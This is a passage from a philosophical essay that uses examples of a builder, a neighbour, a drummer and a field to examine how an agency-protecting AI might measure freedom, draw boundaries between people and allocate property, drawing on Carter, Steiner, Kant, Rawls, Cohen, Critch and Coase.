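This answer depends on the ban being enforced clumsily. Albania needed police and prisons, which restricted a great deal besides worship. A highly capable AI might prevent prayer and nothing else, perhaps by gently interrupting anyone who started. Very few physical movements would become impossible, and nobody would go to prison. Such a ban could remove fewer options than traffic lights do, so Taylor's objection applies again in the case where an AI would be doing the counting. Carter could reply that the ban takes away a valuable specific freedom while barely reducing freedom overall. That seems right, but then an AI that protected only overall freedom would have little reason to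 object to the ban.

Matthew Kramer's *The Quality of Freedom* (2003) takes a middle view. It accepts much of Carter's physical approach but holds that a measure of overall freedom is partly evaluative, so the result has to depend on the importance of the options as well as their physical extent. This deals with the carefully enforced ban on prayer, but somebody has to choose the weights and decide how much physical extent makes up for a given loss of importance.

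Others don't try to measure total freedom. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Ronald Dworkin and the later John Rawls held that freedom isn't valuable as such, and that talk of equal or maximal freedom refers to a list of specific liberties, chosen for reasons other than the value of freedom itself. An AI could protect the liberties on such a list without measuring anyone's agency in bits. But the list would make the ethical judgements explicit, and Heitzig and Potham point out that compiling a list of fundamental capabilities is difficult.

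### Is there a fixed amount of freedom to share out?

A measure can show that one person has gained freedom and another has lost it without showing that an AI could increase the total. The libertarian philosopher Hillel Steiner, who like Carter wants a value-neutral measure, argued that the total never changes. *Symposium on Libertarianism and Land, Rights Theory* quotes his starting point: "We unavoidably restrict one another's freedom."

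Steiner's argument depends on a strict definition, under which a person is unfree to do something only if somebody else's actions make it physically impossible. Threats don't count, although carrying them out does. Every action needs physical things, such as a patch of ground, a tool and the person's own body, so being free to act means that nobody else controls those things. If the neighbour takes control of the field's only gate, the builder loses the freedom to drive through it and the neighbour gains the freedom to decide who does. The total amount of control stays the same because it has only moved from one person to the other.

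Steiner's view implies, surprisingly, that abolishing slavery did not increase total freedom. *Libertarianism and Liberty, Part 3* notes that American abolition freed some 12% of the population, which would have increased the country's total freedom if everyone else's had stayed the same. But slaveholders lost control over other people's bodies and labour, and Steiner counts that loss as equal to the gain. For him, the case against slavery therefore has to be about who should have had that control. This is partly why he treats justice as a question of how to distribute freedom through compatible rights.

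Carter denies that the total is fixed, because one person can stop another from doing something without becoming free to do anything new. For example, the builder and the neighbour might each padlock the gate and refuse to open it for the other, so that neither can enter. Both lose access, and neither gains a new freedom, since either could already have excluded the other by fitting a lock. If they remove the padlocks, both can use the gate at different times. Carter's focus on combinations captures this change, since two people who coordinate can each do many things in sequence that neither can do while they block each other.

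Even if Steiner were right, his claim would apply only to freedom as he defines it. Agency includes being able to do things, so teaching the builder to lay bricks or building the neighbour a footbridge would increase one person's agency without taking any from the other. An AI that protects agency can therefore do more than redistribute it. But when two people want incompatible things from one plot and no other plot would do, Steiner's claim is close to true.

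### Eight houses on one field

Suppose the AI has to give the field either to the builder or to the neighbour, who likes to walk there. For simplicity, whoever doesn't get it has no choice left, and so has 0 bits of power. If the builder gets it, the builder can secure either of two goals, building or not building, and so gains 1 bit. If the neighbour gets it, the neighbour can walk or not walk and also gains 1 bit, so the two options tie.

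Now an architect draws up eight designs, and the AI lists each as a separate goal. Including "do not build", the builder has nine goals, or about 3.2 bits. The field has not changed, and the builder could always have built any of these houses, but under Heitzig and Potham's formula the builder now gets the field. The neighbour could respond in the same way, by mapping thirty-two routes across it.

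| Goals on the AI's list | Builder would gain | Neighbour would gain | Who gets the field? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build or not; walk or not | 1 bit | 1 bit | Tie |
| Eight designs or none; walk or not | 3.2 bits | 1 bit | Builder |
| Eight designs or none; thirty-two routes or none | 3.2 bits | 5.0 bits | Neighbour |

Telling the AI to describe both people's goals in equal detail wouldn't settle this, because it isn't obvious how many walking routes are as detailed as one house design. Carter's physical units would at least measure everyone's options in the same way. But a house involves moving many tonnes of material and a walk involves moving one person, so a physical measure would probably favour the builder in most disputes of this kind, even though nobody had argued that construction is better than walking.

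Heitzig and Potham acknowledge in an appendix that a list of goals can distort the measure, or let someone manipulate it, when some goals come in many more variations than others. They suggest dropping the separate list and treating every possible state of the AI's world model as a possible goal. This stops an architect from adding goals directly, but which differences count then depends on how the world model is built. Brick colours add to the builder's power if the model distinguishes them, but not if it stores only "house" or "no house". In the most convenient version, each state also has its own history, so the same house would count as two goals depending on whether the builder put up the left or right wall first.

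Another option is to weight the goals by how likely people are to have them, which Heitzig and Potham mention as a way for the AI to learn about human goals gradually. If building and not building each have a weight of one half, each of the eight designs gets one sixteenth, so the architect's drawings make no difference and the tie returns. This is the most promising repair of the three, but it makes rare goals count for very little. If one person in a thousand wants to pray five times a day, the AI will give that goal a tiny weight, even though it may be what that person cares about most. This is a serious drawback, because an agency-protecting AI was supposed to protect people with unusual aims.

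Counting is still useful, because an AI can often tell that a person has lost a lot of agency under any reasonable way of dividing up the goals. Somebody locked in a cellar has lost nearly all of it, however long the list of goals is. The method fails in close cases, such as most quarrels between two people with ordinary wishes for the same field.

### Should the power to control someone count?

So far the builder and the neighbour have wanted things from the field, but people also want things from each other. Heitzig and Potham's definition of a goal is broad enough that "the neighbour gets married" and "the neighbour stays single" could both appear on the builder's list.

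Including them can change what the AI does. Suppose the builder has 1 bit and the neighbour has 3, one of which is the choice whether to marry, and the AI could hand that choice to the builder. If the builder's list of options includes the neighbour's marriage, the transfer leaves each with 2 bits. The AI would approve, because it prefers 2 bits each to 3 and 1, as with the stolen van. If the list leaves the marriage out, the builder stays at 1 bit while the neighbour falls to 2, so the AI would refuse. Aversion to inequality was supposed to make the AI reluctant to hand out power over others, but when the list includes the marriage, it favours the transfer because the builder is the weaker party.

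Most people would say that deciding whether someone else marries shouldn't count as part of the builder's agency. But an AI that excluded every goal about what other people do would exclude far too much. The neighbour's wish for an open meadow is partly a wish that the builder won't build, and wanting to sleep undisturbed is partly a wish about what other people do at night. A parent who wants to keep a toddler away from a pond wants to control another person, and few would call that illegitimate.

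Another approach would exclude only goals that people have no right to pursue. The Stanford Encyclopedia traces this idea to John Locke, who distinguished liberty from "licence", and finds similar definitions among modern libertarians such as Robert Nozick. It gives the expected answer about marriage. But the AI was going to measure agency in order to work out what each person may do, and with this approach it would have to know that before it could measure agency. This may be harmless in a dispute about marriage, where nearly everybody agrees on who should decide, but it makes the reasoning circular in the dispute over the field, because the builder and the neighbour disagree about what each of them may do.

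The AI might instead exclude only goals about other people's bodies and personal decisions, and keep goals about objects. This filter would need exceptions for toddlers and for anyone who consents. It assumes that control over people is morally different from control over things, which is a widely shared assumption but still an ethical one, and Steiner measures freedom without it. The filter would also miss a lot of the control over people that comes from controlling objects. Someone who owns the only well in a village can make the other villagers do almost anything, even if every goal on the owner's list is about water.

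## Can equal boundaries around each person settle the conflict?

An older idea is to give each person the same protected sphere, made up of their body, some possessions and some decisions. Nobody may enter another person's sphere without consent, and people may do as they like inside their own. An AI that followed this idea wouldn't need to measure the builder's agency against the neighbour's, but it would need to know where the boundaries are.

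### Four versions of the idea

Immanuel Kant held in *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797) that an action is right if it can coexist with everyone's freedom under a universal law. He meant freedom in a narrow sense, which Arthur Ripstein's *Force and Freedom* (2009), an influential modern reading of Kant, explains as independence, meaning that nobody else gets to decide which purposes your body and belongings serve. A shopper who buys the last carton of milk leaves you with fewer options but hasn't taken control of your body or belongings. Ripstein also imagines a stranger who lets himself into your house while you are out, naps on your bed on his own sheets and leaves no trace. You have lost no options and may never find out, so a measure of power would show no change. Ripstein thinks the stranger has wronged you anyway, because he used your house for his purposes without asking.

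Hillel Steiner adds a requirement he calls compossibility. Everyone must be able to exercise their rights at the same time without violating anyone else's. A right to build on a field and a right to walk across all of it fail this test, because two people couldn't exercise both at once. In *An Essay on Rights* (1994), Steiner argues that rights can avoid such clashes if each one gives a person control of a particular physical thing for a particular time. If the builder controls the field from Monday to Thursday and the neighbour controls it for the rest of the week, their rights never conflict. This would be convenient for an AI, which could look up whose decision it is.

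An AI that knows where the boundaries are still has to decide how to treat them. If its goal were to minimise the number of assaults, it would commit one to prevent two. Robert Nozick rejected this reasoning in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), arguing that rights are side constraints, which limit what anyone may do in pursuit of any goal, including protecting rights. Heitzig and Potham's formula lets small gains to 199 villagers outweigh one villager's last choice, which a side constraint would forbid.

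But a side constraint applies only to an agent's own conduct. An AI bound only by side constraints would never assault anyone, but it could watch an assault without violating them. Its designers would have to add a duty to stop people from crossing each other's boundaries and decide how far the AI may go to stop them. Nozick also left open whether side constraints may be violated to avoid a catastrophe.

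Under John Stuart Mill's harm principle, from *On Liberty* (1859), society may use force against an adult's will only to prevent harm to other people. The person's own good isn't a sufficient reason, so an AI that followed Mill wouldn't stop a smoker from driving to the tobacconist. Harm to others makes interference permissible, but Mill didn't think society should interfere every time someone causes it.

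### An assault, a job and a drum kit

The four views agree about assault and mostly agree about competition for a job. They disagree about noise, and none of them gives a definite answer.

| | Punching somebody | Getting a job that another applicant wanted | Drumming next door at 11 p.m. |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kant, as Ripstein reads him | Wrong, because the attacker takes charge of another person's body | Allowed, because the job never belonged to the rival | Depends on how much quiet goes with having a home |
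| Steiner | Wrong, because the victim has the right to control that body | Allowed, because the employer controls the post and the wages | Depends on who controls the air that carries the sound |
| Nozick | Wrong, even as a way to prevent more punches | Allowed, if everybody acted within their rights | Crosses a boundary, but a total ban would forbid too much |
| Mill | Harmful, so society may stop it | A real loss, but one that society should permit | Society may regulate it if the harm is serious enough |

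Boundaries differ most from weighing in the case of the job. Mill admitted that whoever wins a competition gains from other people's disappointment, but he thought society should step in only against force, fraud or treachery. Because the hiring decision changes both applicants' power, an AI maximising Heitzig and Potham's aggregate would have a reason to steer the job towards the weaker applicant. With boundaries, the AI can leave the decision to the employer. That's a large practical advantage, because people constantly compete for customers, seats and partners, and few would want an AI to adjudicate each contest.

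Noise is harder because sound doesn't stop at a wall. If every physical effect on another person's property counted as a crossing, nobody could light a lamp near a neighbour's window. Pollution raises the same problem, and Nozick, a leading defender of rights as constraints, resorted to weighing when he discussed it. He accepted that banning all pollution would exclude too much, and suggested that a society should presumably permit the polluting activities whose benefits exceed their harms.

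### Boundaries in alignment research

The AI researcher Andrew Critch (2022) argues in *«Boundaries», Part 1* that game theory and bargaining theory have overlooked boundaries. He defines a boundary as a layer that physically or cognitively separates a living system from its surroundings. His examples include a cell membrane, a person's skin, the fence around a family's yard, a computer firewall and a national border. He thinks observers can often find these layers in the world, so their location isn't wholly a matter of opinion.

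Critch mainly applies boundaries to the disagreement point, or fallback, in a negotiation. Standard bargaining theories treat the fallback as fixed. In practice, one party can change the other's fallback in response to events during the talks, a limitation that John Nash acknowledged in 1953. For example, if somebody makes an unacceptable threat in a business negotiation, you might go to the police instead of simply going home. Critch points out that a fixed fallback requires a protected place to walk away to, which for many people is their home. To identify the fallback, he would first look for a strong physical boundary around each party. If there isn't one, he would look for a social convention that protects a weaker boundary. Failing that, he would ask whether the parties would have agreed to respect each other's boundaries from behind a veil of ignorance, before they knew which side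 they'd be on.

This supplies part of what was missing from the negotiation over the field. If talks fail, the builder and the neighbour can both go home, and neither has to worry about what the other will do there. But the field isn't inside either home, so they still don't know whether the digger is allowed to start in the morning. Looking for physical boundaries won't help much, because the builder could fence the field tonight, and the fence would show only that somebody put it up.

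In a later part of the series, *«Boundaries», Part 3a*, Critch gives a mathematical definition. He divides the world into a living system's interior, an active boundary through which it acts, a passive boundary through which it perceives, and the environment. In a person, these might be the brain and other organs, the muscles and voice, the senses, and everything else. A perfect boundary would let the environment influence the interior only through perception. Critch calls any other inward influence infiltration and measures it with a form of the mutual information used to define empowerment:

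infiltration = I(next interior and actions ; present environment | present interior, actions and perceptions)

The vertical bar means "given that we already know". Infiltration is how much an observer who already knows the person's present thoughts, actions and perceptions could still learn from the environment about their next thoughts and actions. It is calculated at each moment and combined over time. A device that directly altered someone's brain would raise it. Exfiltration is information that leaks out other than through the person's actions, and a mind-reading scanner would raise it.

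Critch also requires the system to make decisions that keep it in existence as a decision-maker. This lets him distinguish crossing a boundary from violating it. When two single-celled paramecia exchange DNA, both open their membranes. If each does so through its own decision-making process, their boundaries are crossed but not violated. Surgery on a consenting patient is similar.

The definition handles brain implants better than conflicts between neighbours. Drumming reaches the sleeper through the ears, so it counts as perception and adds nothing to infiltration, however loud it is, and the same is true of a lie. A punch also lands on the skin first. It would count as a violation if it damaged the victim's ability to go on making decisions, but a slap might not. Infiltration also depends on what actually tends to happen, so a house that no burglar ever tries to enter scores the same whether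 its door is locked or open. Kant's independence instead concerns whether other people are entitled to come in.

Critch suspects that colonies of living things tend to develop standard ways of respecting boundaries, because creatures with very different preferences can still agree about information and causes. He calls this speculation, though he thinks there is a theorem to prove. Such a theorem would show that living things tend to settle on some boundaries, but these needn't be equal or fair, since many animals respect territories that the strongest of them established.

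### Leaving other people's backyards alone

In his essay *Being nicer than Clippy*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith defends boundaries as an alternative to optimising values. Clippy is a nickname for a hypothetical AI that converts the whole world into paperclips. Carlsmith imagines kind, law-abiding people whose main hobby is making paperclips and stacking them in their own backyards. Others may find this pointless, but most liberals would leave them alone, as they do stamp collectors. He calls a preference about what others do within their own space a "meddling preference".

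An AI that tried to make the world as good as possible would have preferences about what each person does in their own backyard, because a better hobby would improve the world. Carlsmith observes that this holds for most ways of ranking whole worlds, including utilitarian ones, so a kind optimiser and a paperclip maximiser could both end up ignoring the boundaries between people. An AI that maximises aggregate power has a similar problem, because it would have a reason to rearrange the backyards whenever the result gave people more power overall. Amartya Sen proved that respect for private spheres can also conflict with giving people what they unanimously prefer.

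Carlsmith lists questions that an ethic of boundaries has to answer, such as when something becomes someone's, whether wild animals have a right to their territory, and whether a society may tax rich paperclip-makers to help poor people who would rather make staples. He also thinks that intervening across a boundary is often justified because it prevents a worse violation on the other side, as when someone is torturing a child in their own living room.

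New technology can also shift these boundaries. Today most people would say that what somebody runs on a home computer is their own business. Carlsmith argues that this would change if home computers could run digital minds capable of suffering. An AI that permanently enforced the boundaries of 2026 might therefore protect something that people later recognise as torture.

Someone also has to enforce the boundaries, and an enforcer strong enough to stop every trespass could commit any trespass itself. Liberal government generally faces this problem, and societies have handled it with elections, courts and divided powers. It would be more serious with a very capable AI, because people might have no way to resist if the AI, or whoever controlled it, stopped respecting their boundaries.

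People can also lose influence without anyone crossing a boundary. Carlsmith supposes that the paperclip-makers are unusually productive and well organised. They come to own most of the economy through honest work and fair trade, and eventually turn most of the resources within reach of human civilisation into paperclips. Everybody else keeps a secure and very large backyard. Carlsmith thinks this would be a catastrophic waste, but a different kind of wrong from killing people and taking their things. He compares it to one country racing another to settle uninhabited land. A rule against crossing boundaries doesn't determine who should get land that isn't yet within anyone's boundary, and the field may be land of that kind.

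### Equal rules with unequal results

Requiring that everyone have the same sphere doesn't let an AI set its boundaries without taking sides, because rules that favor different people can all meet that requirement. Suppose a drummer gets home at 6 p.m. and the person next door goes to bed at 9 p.m. If the rule forbids drumming after 8 p.m., the drummer can play for two hours each evening and the neighbor loses no sleep. If it forbids drumming after midnight, the drummer can play for six hours and the neighbor loses three hours of sleep. Both rules apply to both people in the same words, as would a complete ban or no ban at all.

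Requiring the same rule for everyone is still useful because it excludes rules that favour a named person or group. For example, a village couldn't allow only council members to drum. But the requirement leaves open the choice of hour, which is what the two neighbours are arguing about.

Equality could apply to the size of each person's sphere instead of the wording of the rule. The AI would then have to compare the size of an evening's drumming with the size of a night's sleep, which brings back all the difficulties of measuring agency. Equality could also mean that the rule must burden everyone equally. But a curfew doesn't burden a person who doesn't play an instrument, so the AI would have to compare how much drumming matters to one neighbour with how much sleep matters to the other. Boundaries were attractive because they seemed to avoid that comparison.

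Steiner's requirement doesn't determine the hour either, because people can jointly exercise their rights under an 8 p.m. curfew or a midnight one. They can also do so in a village where one landlord owns everything and the rest need permission to stand anywhere. Steiner rejects that village on the separate ground that people are entitled to equal shares of natural resources. Ownership makes the question harder in any case, because one person's property restricts everyone else's freedom, as the philosopher G. A. Cohen stressed. The economist Ronald Coase pointed out that protecting the sleeper from the drummer harms the drummer.

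### Hart's objection and the village meeting

The best-known debate about this problem concerns John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1971). Rawls proposed that each person should have an equal right to the most extensive total system of basic liberties compatible with a similar system for all. A society could restrict liberty only for the sake of liberty. He gave rules of debate as an example. People who accept them can't speak whenever they like, but freedom of speech would lose its value without them.

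H. L. A. Hart, a legal philosopher, replied in *Rawls on Liberty and Its Priority* (1973) that the example of rules of debate doesn't support the principle. The rules give people a more valuable liberty in exchange for a less valuable one, rather than a larger liberty, and anyone who approves of the exchange has already judged what speaking is for.

Suppose, for example, that the two hundred villagers who own the field have a hundred minutes to discuss it. With no rules, all of them may talk for the full hundred minutes, though nobody will hear much. They could also give each person 30 seconds, or draw lots for ten speeches of ten minutes. Everyone has the same rights under each arrangement. The first gives people the most freedom to talk, the second ensures that everyone gets a turn, and the third gives them a chance to hear a developed argument. The villagers can't tell which arrangement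 offers the most extensive liberty until they decide whether the liberty that matters is talking, being counted or being understood.

Hart's point also applies to the field. A rule that lets people build on open land and a rule that lets them walk across it are both rules about liberty. Anyone choosing between them has to judge how valuable building and walking are.

### Rawls's reply

Rawls (1981), in *The Basic Liberties and Their Priority*, accepted that his earlier book had given no satisfactory criterion for adjusting liberties to one another. He changed the principle to give each person an equal right to "a fully adequate scheme" of basic liberties instead of the most extensive one. The liberties he lists are freedom of thought and conscience, the political liberties, freedom of association, the liberty and integrity of the person, and the rights covered by the rule of law.

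Each liberty on the list has what Rawls calls a "central range of application". A society may regulate a liberty to fit it together with the others, as long as it protects this central range. Limiting speeches to 30 seconds is regulation, because the villagers can still argue for anything they like. Forbidding them to argue for a religious or political doctrine is a restriction on what they may say, which is much more serious.

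The liberties on the list always outweigh reasons of public good. A government can't deny a group the vote because its members would block policies that promote economic growth. It can limit a basic liberty only for the sake of other basic liberties. Rawls wanted the list to be short because, if it included every freedom people care about, the liberties would constantly conflict and society would be back to balancing them without guidance.

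Rawls suggested drawing up the list by surveying the liberties that successful democratic constitutions protect. Another method is to ask which liberties people need in order to develop and exercise two moral powers over a complete life: a capacity for a sense of justice and a capacity to form, revise and pursue a view of what is worth doing. Religious freedom is closely connected to the second power, unlike driving through a junction without stopping, so this method gives the expected answer about Albania without counting prevented acts.

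Rawls answers the example of the debate well, but he concedes much of Hart's argument. He says openly that the liberties rest on a recognisably liberal conception of the person. Someone who believes that a good life consists of obeying inherited duties may see little value in the power to revise one's aims, and so may reject his list of liberties. An AI that used the list would be relying on a widely shared ethical view. That could be right, but the AI would then be judging which freedoms matter.

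The revised principle also leaves many everyday conflicts open. More than one scheme can be fully adequate, and Rawls leaves the detailed choices to the people who write constitutions, pass laws and decide court cases. His list of basic liberties doesn't include building a house on this field or walking across it. Freedoms outside the list have only a general presumption in their favour and whatever support they get from the rest of his theory of justice. That probably isn't enough to settle on an hour for the drummer and the sleeper.

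### Worse off than what?

Mill's principle, under which the AI could leave people free until somebody suffers harm, may not avoid these problems. Harming a person means making them worse off than some baseline, and the choice of baseline can decide the case.

One possible baseline is the person's situation beforehand. An unemployed applicant who doesn't get a job is no worse off than before, so by this test the successful rival did no harm, which seems right. But a shopkeeper whose customers leave for a new shop is worse off, so opening the new shop would count as harm. And someone who moved in next to a drummer never had a quiet house there, so the drummer could go on playing all night without harming them.

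The AI could instead judge harm by comparing what happened with what would have happened otherwise. By that measure, the rival has harmed the applicant, who would have got the job if the rival hadn't applied. The measure also implies, absurdly, that a thug who punches a man does him no harm if another thug would have done the same a second later, because the man is no worse off than he would have been.

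The baseline that best fits most people's judgements is what the person was entitled to. The applicant had no right to the job, and the man had a right not to be punched by anybody. In *Harm to Others* (1984), the most detailed modern defence of the harm principle, Joel Feinberg similarly defines a harm as a setback to someone's interests that also wrongs them. Mill came close to this view when he wrote of interests that ought to count as rights.

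The drawback is that an AI can no longer use harm to find the boundaries. To know whether the drummer is harming the sleeper, it has to know how much quiet the sleeper is entitled to, which is the question it was trying to answer. Harm caused through words adds another complication, because listeners decide how to respond.

An AI's own past behaviour can affect the baseline too. Suppose it has kept diggers off the meadow for ten years and now stops. The neighbour is worse off than last week, but no worse off than if nobody had ever built the AI. The same question of which baseline to use arose about the bystander whom Yang and colleagues' assistant left behind a box.

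### Which conflicts do boundaries settle?

Equal boundaries clearly forbid killing, assault, kidnapping and forced marriage, but equality alone doesn't explain why. Thomas Hobbes described a condition without government in which everyone has an equal right to everything, even to one another's bodies. Ruling out that right takes something like Kant's idea of independence, that a person's body is theirs to use and nobody else's. Hardly anyone today rejects this for adults, though many societies denied it to slaves and married women.

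Bodies are also easier than fields because each one already has a person living in it, so the AI doesn't have to allocate them. When the builder asks for control over the neighbour's marriage, the AI can refuse without checking whether the builder or the neighbour has fewer bits. It can also return the stolen van to its owner if nobody disputes who owns it. There are exceptions for children and unconscious people, but most are familiar from medicine and law.

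Noise, smoke, risk and the use of open land are different, because there are several ways to draw equal boundaries and each suits some people better than others. If each delivery drone flight had a one in ten million chance of hurting a passer-by, a rule against imposing any risk would ground every drone and ban every car. A limit of one in a million per flight would allow the drones and a limit of one in a billion would ground them, but under either limit all passers-by would have the same protection as one another.

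Kant thought that reasonable people would face such disagreements even if they all meant well. Outside a system of public law, each person has to act on their own judgement about where rights begin and end, and so imposes it on others. His solution was a shared authority that could make laws and settle disputes on everyone's behalf. Ripstein stresses that this authority is more than a convenience, because without it people remain subject to one another's private choices.

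The argument counts against letting an AI choose the curfew. Ten o'clock might be a sensible hour, but if the AI picks it, the drummer and the sleeper both become subject to the choice of the AI or its developer. If the village council has set an hour, the AI can enforce it. If not, the AI could ask the council to decide, and in the meantime stop the sleeper from breaking the drums.

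## Who should control a thing that two people want to use?

Ownership is harder to settle than a curfew because much of what an owner gets is the power to keep other people out. If the builder owns the field, the builder can put up a house, graze sheep or leave it empty, while the other villagers need permission to use it. An AI that protects agency therefore can't just enforce existing property titles, since each one gives its owner options by taking them away from everyone else. It also has to consider who should hold the titles, or find a way for people to work that out between themselves.

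### Does a fence reduce anybody's freedom?

G. A. Cohen thought that a distribution of property is a distribution of rights to interfere with people. *Cohen on Money* (2006) reproduces a passage in which Cohen points out that an owner may use a thing without interference, while anyone else who tries will normally meet with some. Money can remove that interference, for example when the owner offers the thing for rent. Someone who boards a train without the fare is able to sit in the seat, but the guard will put them off at the next station. In *Freedom and Money*, Cohen argued against Isaiah Berlin that poor people therefore lack freedom itself, not only the means to use it.

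Many libertarians reply that only a violation of rights can reduce freedom. According to Nozick, when other people limit someone's options, that person's choice is involuntary only if the others had no right to act as they did. On this view, if the builder owns the field, fencing it takes no freedom from the neighbour, who never had a right to walk there.

Cohen objected that this reasoning is circular, because Nozick explains justice as the absence of coercion and then explains coercion as the violation of rights. If the builder's title to the field already determines what counts as freedom, nobody can use freedom to show that the field should belong to the builder. *Libertarianism, Freedom and the Problem of Circularity* (Dominiak, 2018) quotes this objection and then tries to answer it. Cohen also gives the example of two farmers, Fred and Giles. Fred fences land over which Victor has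 a right of way. Giles fences similar land that William has been crossing only because Giles didn't mind. On Nozick's account, Fred forces Victor to take another route but Giles doesn't force William. Cohen thinks that both farmers force the walkers to go round, even though only Fred acts wrongly.

Dominiak replies that Cohen's view leads to a contradiction. If Giles forced William to walk further, William would be spending effort involuntarily, which would violate his right to his own labour. Giles would then have a duty not to put up the fence, but the example assumes that he is free to. The argument is valid, but it relies on the libertarian premise that forcing people to do something always violates their rights. Cohen has no reason to accept that premise, and can say that Giles forces William to go round and is entitled to, just as a court may force a debtor to pay.

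A variation by Alan Wertheimer, which Dominiak also quotes, supports the libertarian side more strongly. Suppose each farmer sells the walker a key to a gate in the fence. Victor could demand his money back, because he has paid for something he was already entitled to, but William couldn't. Wertheimer accepts that, in a descriptive sense, both farmers force the walkers to pay. But to decide which payment should stand, we need to know who had a right to do what.

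Some libertarians have given up the rights-based definition of freedom. In *Against Moralized Freedom*, Zwolinski (2013) accepts that property restricts freedom and thinks libertarians have a better way to defend property. But *Mr. Morgan's Yacht*, an essay largely sympathetic to Cohen, warns that an idea of freedom with no moral content may no longer explain why freedom matters.

An AI could use both ideas if it kept them separate. It could record that the neighbour loses a walk because of the fence, and then ask whether the builder is entitled to impose that loss. If it used only the rights-based definition, it would never count a lawful fence as a loss, however many people the fence shut out.

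### Having nowhere to be

That loss can be very large for people who own nothing. Waldron (1991), in *Homelessness and the Issue of Freedom*, starts from the truism that every action has to happen somewhere, so a person who isn't free to be anywhere isn't free to do anything. Most people have at least one private place where they may stay whenever they like. Homeless people have none, so they depend on streets, parks and other common property. Waldron imagines a country in which private owners have bought all of these too. People without land would always be trespassing, and could be there only because some owner tolerated them. Herbert Spencer described the same prospect in 1851 and took it as a reason to prohibit private ownership of land.

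Waldron's argument uses only negative freedom. Homeless people can usually climb a wall or open a door, but the likelihood that somebody will drag them out again stops them. He also notes that laws against sleeping or washing mostly apply only to particular places. A rule against sleeping in parks barely affects people with bedrooms, but if similar rules cover every public place, a homeless person may have nowhere to sleep lawfully.

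A capable AI could make this worse without any change in the law. Waldron mentions that homeless people sometimes shelter in empty houses. Owners and police presumably miss or tolerate some of this, but an AI that guarded every door would stop it.

Waldron concludes only that anyone who values liberty should be alert to what property rules take away, not that the rules are wrong. He had gone further in *The Right to Private Property* (1988), where, according to *Jeremy Waldron and the Basic Income Debate* (2024), he argued that neither of the two main justifications for private property succeeds unless everyone has access to at least subsistence. This suggests that before an AI helps to exclude somebody from a place, it should at least check that they have somewhere else to go. That check is worth making, but it won't settle the quarrel over the field, because the builder and the neighbour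 both have homes.

### How does anyone become the first owner?

Landowners usually justify their ownership by pointing to the person who sold or gave them the land. If we trace the land's owners back far enough, we reach somebody who took it without buying it from anyone.

John Locke argued in his *Second Treatise of Government* (1689) that people can acquire unowned land by working it, as long as they leave "enough, and as good" for others. This condition is easy to meet when similar land is plentiful, but it may rule out every acquisition when land runs short. Whoever takes the last field leaves nothing for the next person, so taking it is wrong. But then whoever took the second-last field left no field that anyone else could rightfully take, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier acquisition, back to the first.

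Nozick avoided this result by weakening the proviso. On his version, taking a thing is permissible if nobody ends up worse off overall than if it had stayed in common use. Suppose the builder and the neighbour each make 10 a year by grazing animals on the unowned field. The builder fences it, farms it more efficiently, makes 20 a year, and pays the neighbour 11 a year to work there. The neighbour has lost the use of the field but is 1 a year better off, so the acquisition is permissible.

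Nozick's proviso would also have allowed the neighbour to fence the field first and hire the builder, so whoever is quicker gets the 20. Cohen objected that Nozick compares private ownership only with leaving the land in common, and ignores what would have happened if somebody else had owned it or everyone had owned it together. The proviso also lets income make up for lost authority. The neighbour now takes orders on land where nobody used to give any, and an AI that protects agency should count that as a loss, even though the neighbour earns more.

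Cohen (1986) argues in *Self Ownership* that if people own themselves and can acquire equally strong rights over unequal shares of nature, great inequality can build up without limit. He also questions the assumption that land starts out belonging to nobody. If it started out belonging to everyone jointly, the builder would have needed the neighbour's agreement before putting in the first fence post. Gordon replies in *Analytical Marxism versus Libertarian Rights* that libertarians don't beg the question by assuming that such collective rights don't exist. Even if he is right, the assumption still determines who may fence the field, so an AI that adopted it would be taking a side.

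An AI that followed Kant wouldn't have to work out who first acquired the field properly. Kant held that one person can't permanently oblige everyone else to keep off a piece of land just by deciding to take it. The occupant's right is provisional until the shared authority that Kant wanted for other boundary disputes can confirm it, but other people still may not simply drive the occupant away. The AI could therefore stop the neighbour from pulling down the builder's fence, and the builder from pouring concrete, until the village or a court had decided. But waiting tends to favour whoever already has possession, and the neighbour would have little reason to accept the decision of a council that the builder's family controlled.

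### Coase's two claims

If the AI could leave the builder and the neighbour to bargain, it might matter less who starts out with the right. Coase's *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960) makes two claims that seem to support this. The first is that interference is reciprocal, as with the drummer and the sleeper. When a factory's smoke harmed its neighbours, Coase thought economists should ask which side should be allowed to harm the other, whereas they had usually asked how to restrain the factory.

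His second claim is that if bargaining costs nothing, the parties will use their resources the same way whoever holds the right. He imagined a rancher whose cattle stray onto a farmer's crops. Two cattle destroy $3 worth of crops a year, and three destroy $6 worth. If the rancher has to pay for the damage, the third animal costs him an extra $3. If he doesn't have to pay, the farmer will offer him up to $3 to get rid of the third animal, so keeping it means turning down $3. In both cases, the rancher will keep the animal only if it brings in more than $3 on top of its other costs.

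Economists at the University of Chicago took some persuading. Medema (2020) reports in *The Coase Theorem at Sixty* that the editor Aaron Director objected that businesses would do too much damage if they weren't liable for it. The example shows how to answer this objection, because turning down an offer costs the rancher money just as paying a bill does.

Economists now call the second claim the Coase theorem, although Coase didn't set out to write a theorem. Medema describes the costless bargain as a convenient fiction and says Coase devoted about two-thirds of the article to real institutions and their costs. People have to find each other, negotiate, write contracts and check that everyone keeps to them. When that costs more than the parties would gain, they won't make the deal, and the initial right determines how they use the land.

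### What is the open field worth?

Suppose that, in the earlier bargain over the field, the house is worth £10,000 to the builder, the open land is worth £6,000 to the neighbour, and bargaining is free. If the neighbour has the right to keep the field open, the builder will buy that right, and the deal creates a gain of £4,000. If they split the gain equally, the price is £8,000, so the builder ends up with £2,000 and the neighbour with £8,000. If the builder has the right to build, the neighbour can't offer enough to stop the house and gets nothing.

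The house goes up either way, as Coase predicted, but the neighbour ends up 8 better off with the right than without it. This is because the right sets the disagreement point, which is what each person gets if they make no deal. If the neighbour holds the right, the builder gets 0 and the neighbour gets 6 without a deal. If the builder holds it, the builder gets 10 and the neighbour gets 0, and no deal can improve on that.

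*Two-Person Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1953) describes two ways to work out which deal two rational bargainers would reach. One is to model the negotiation step by step, and the other is to list properties that a solution should have and show that only one solution has them all. *The Bargaining Problem* (Nash, 1950) takes the second approach. It requires that no other deal would make both people better off, that people in identical positions get identical results, that the units used to measure each person's satisfaction don't affect the deal, and that removing deals they wouldn't have chosen doesn't change the one they reach. The only rule that meets all four requirements is to choose the deal that maximises the product of the two people's gains over what each would get without a deal.

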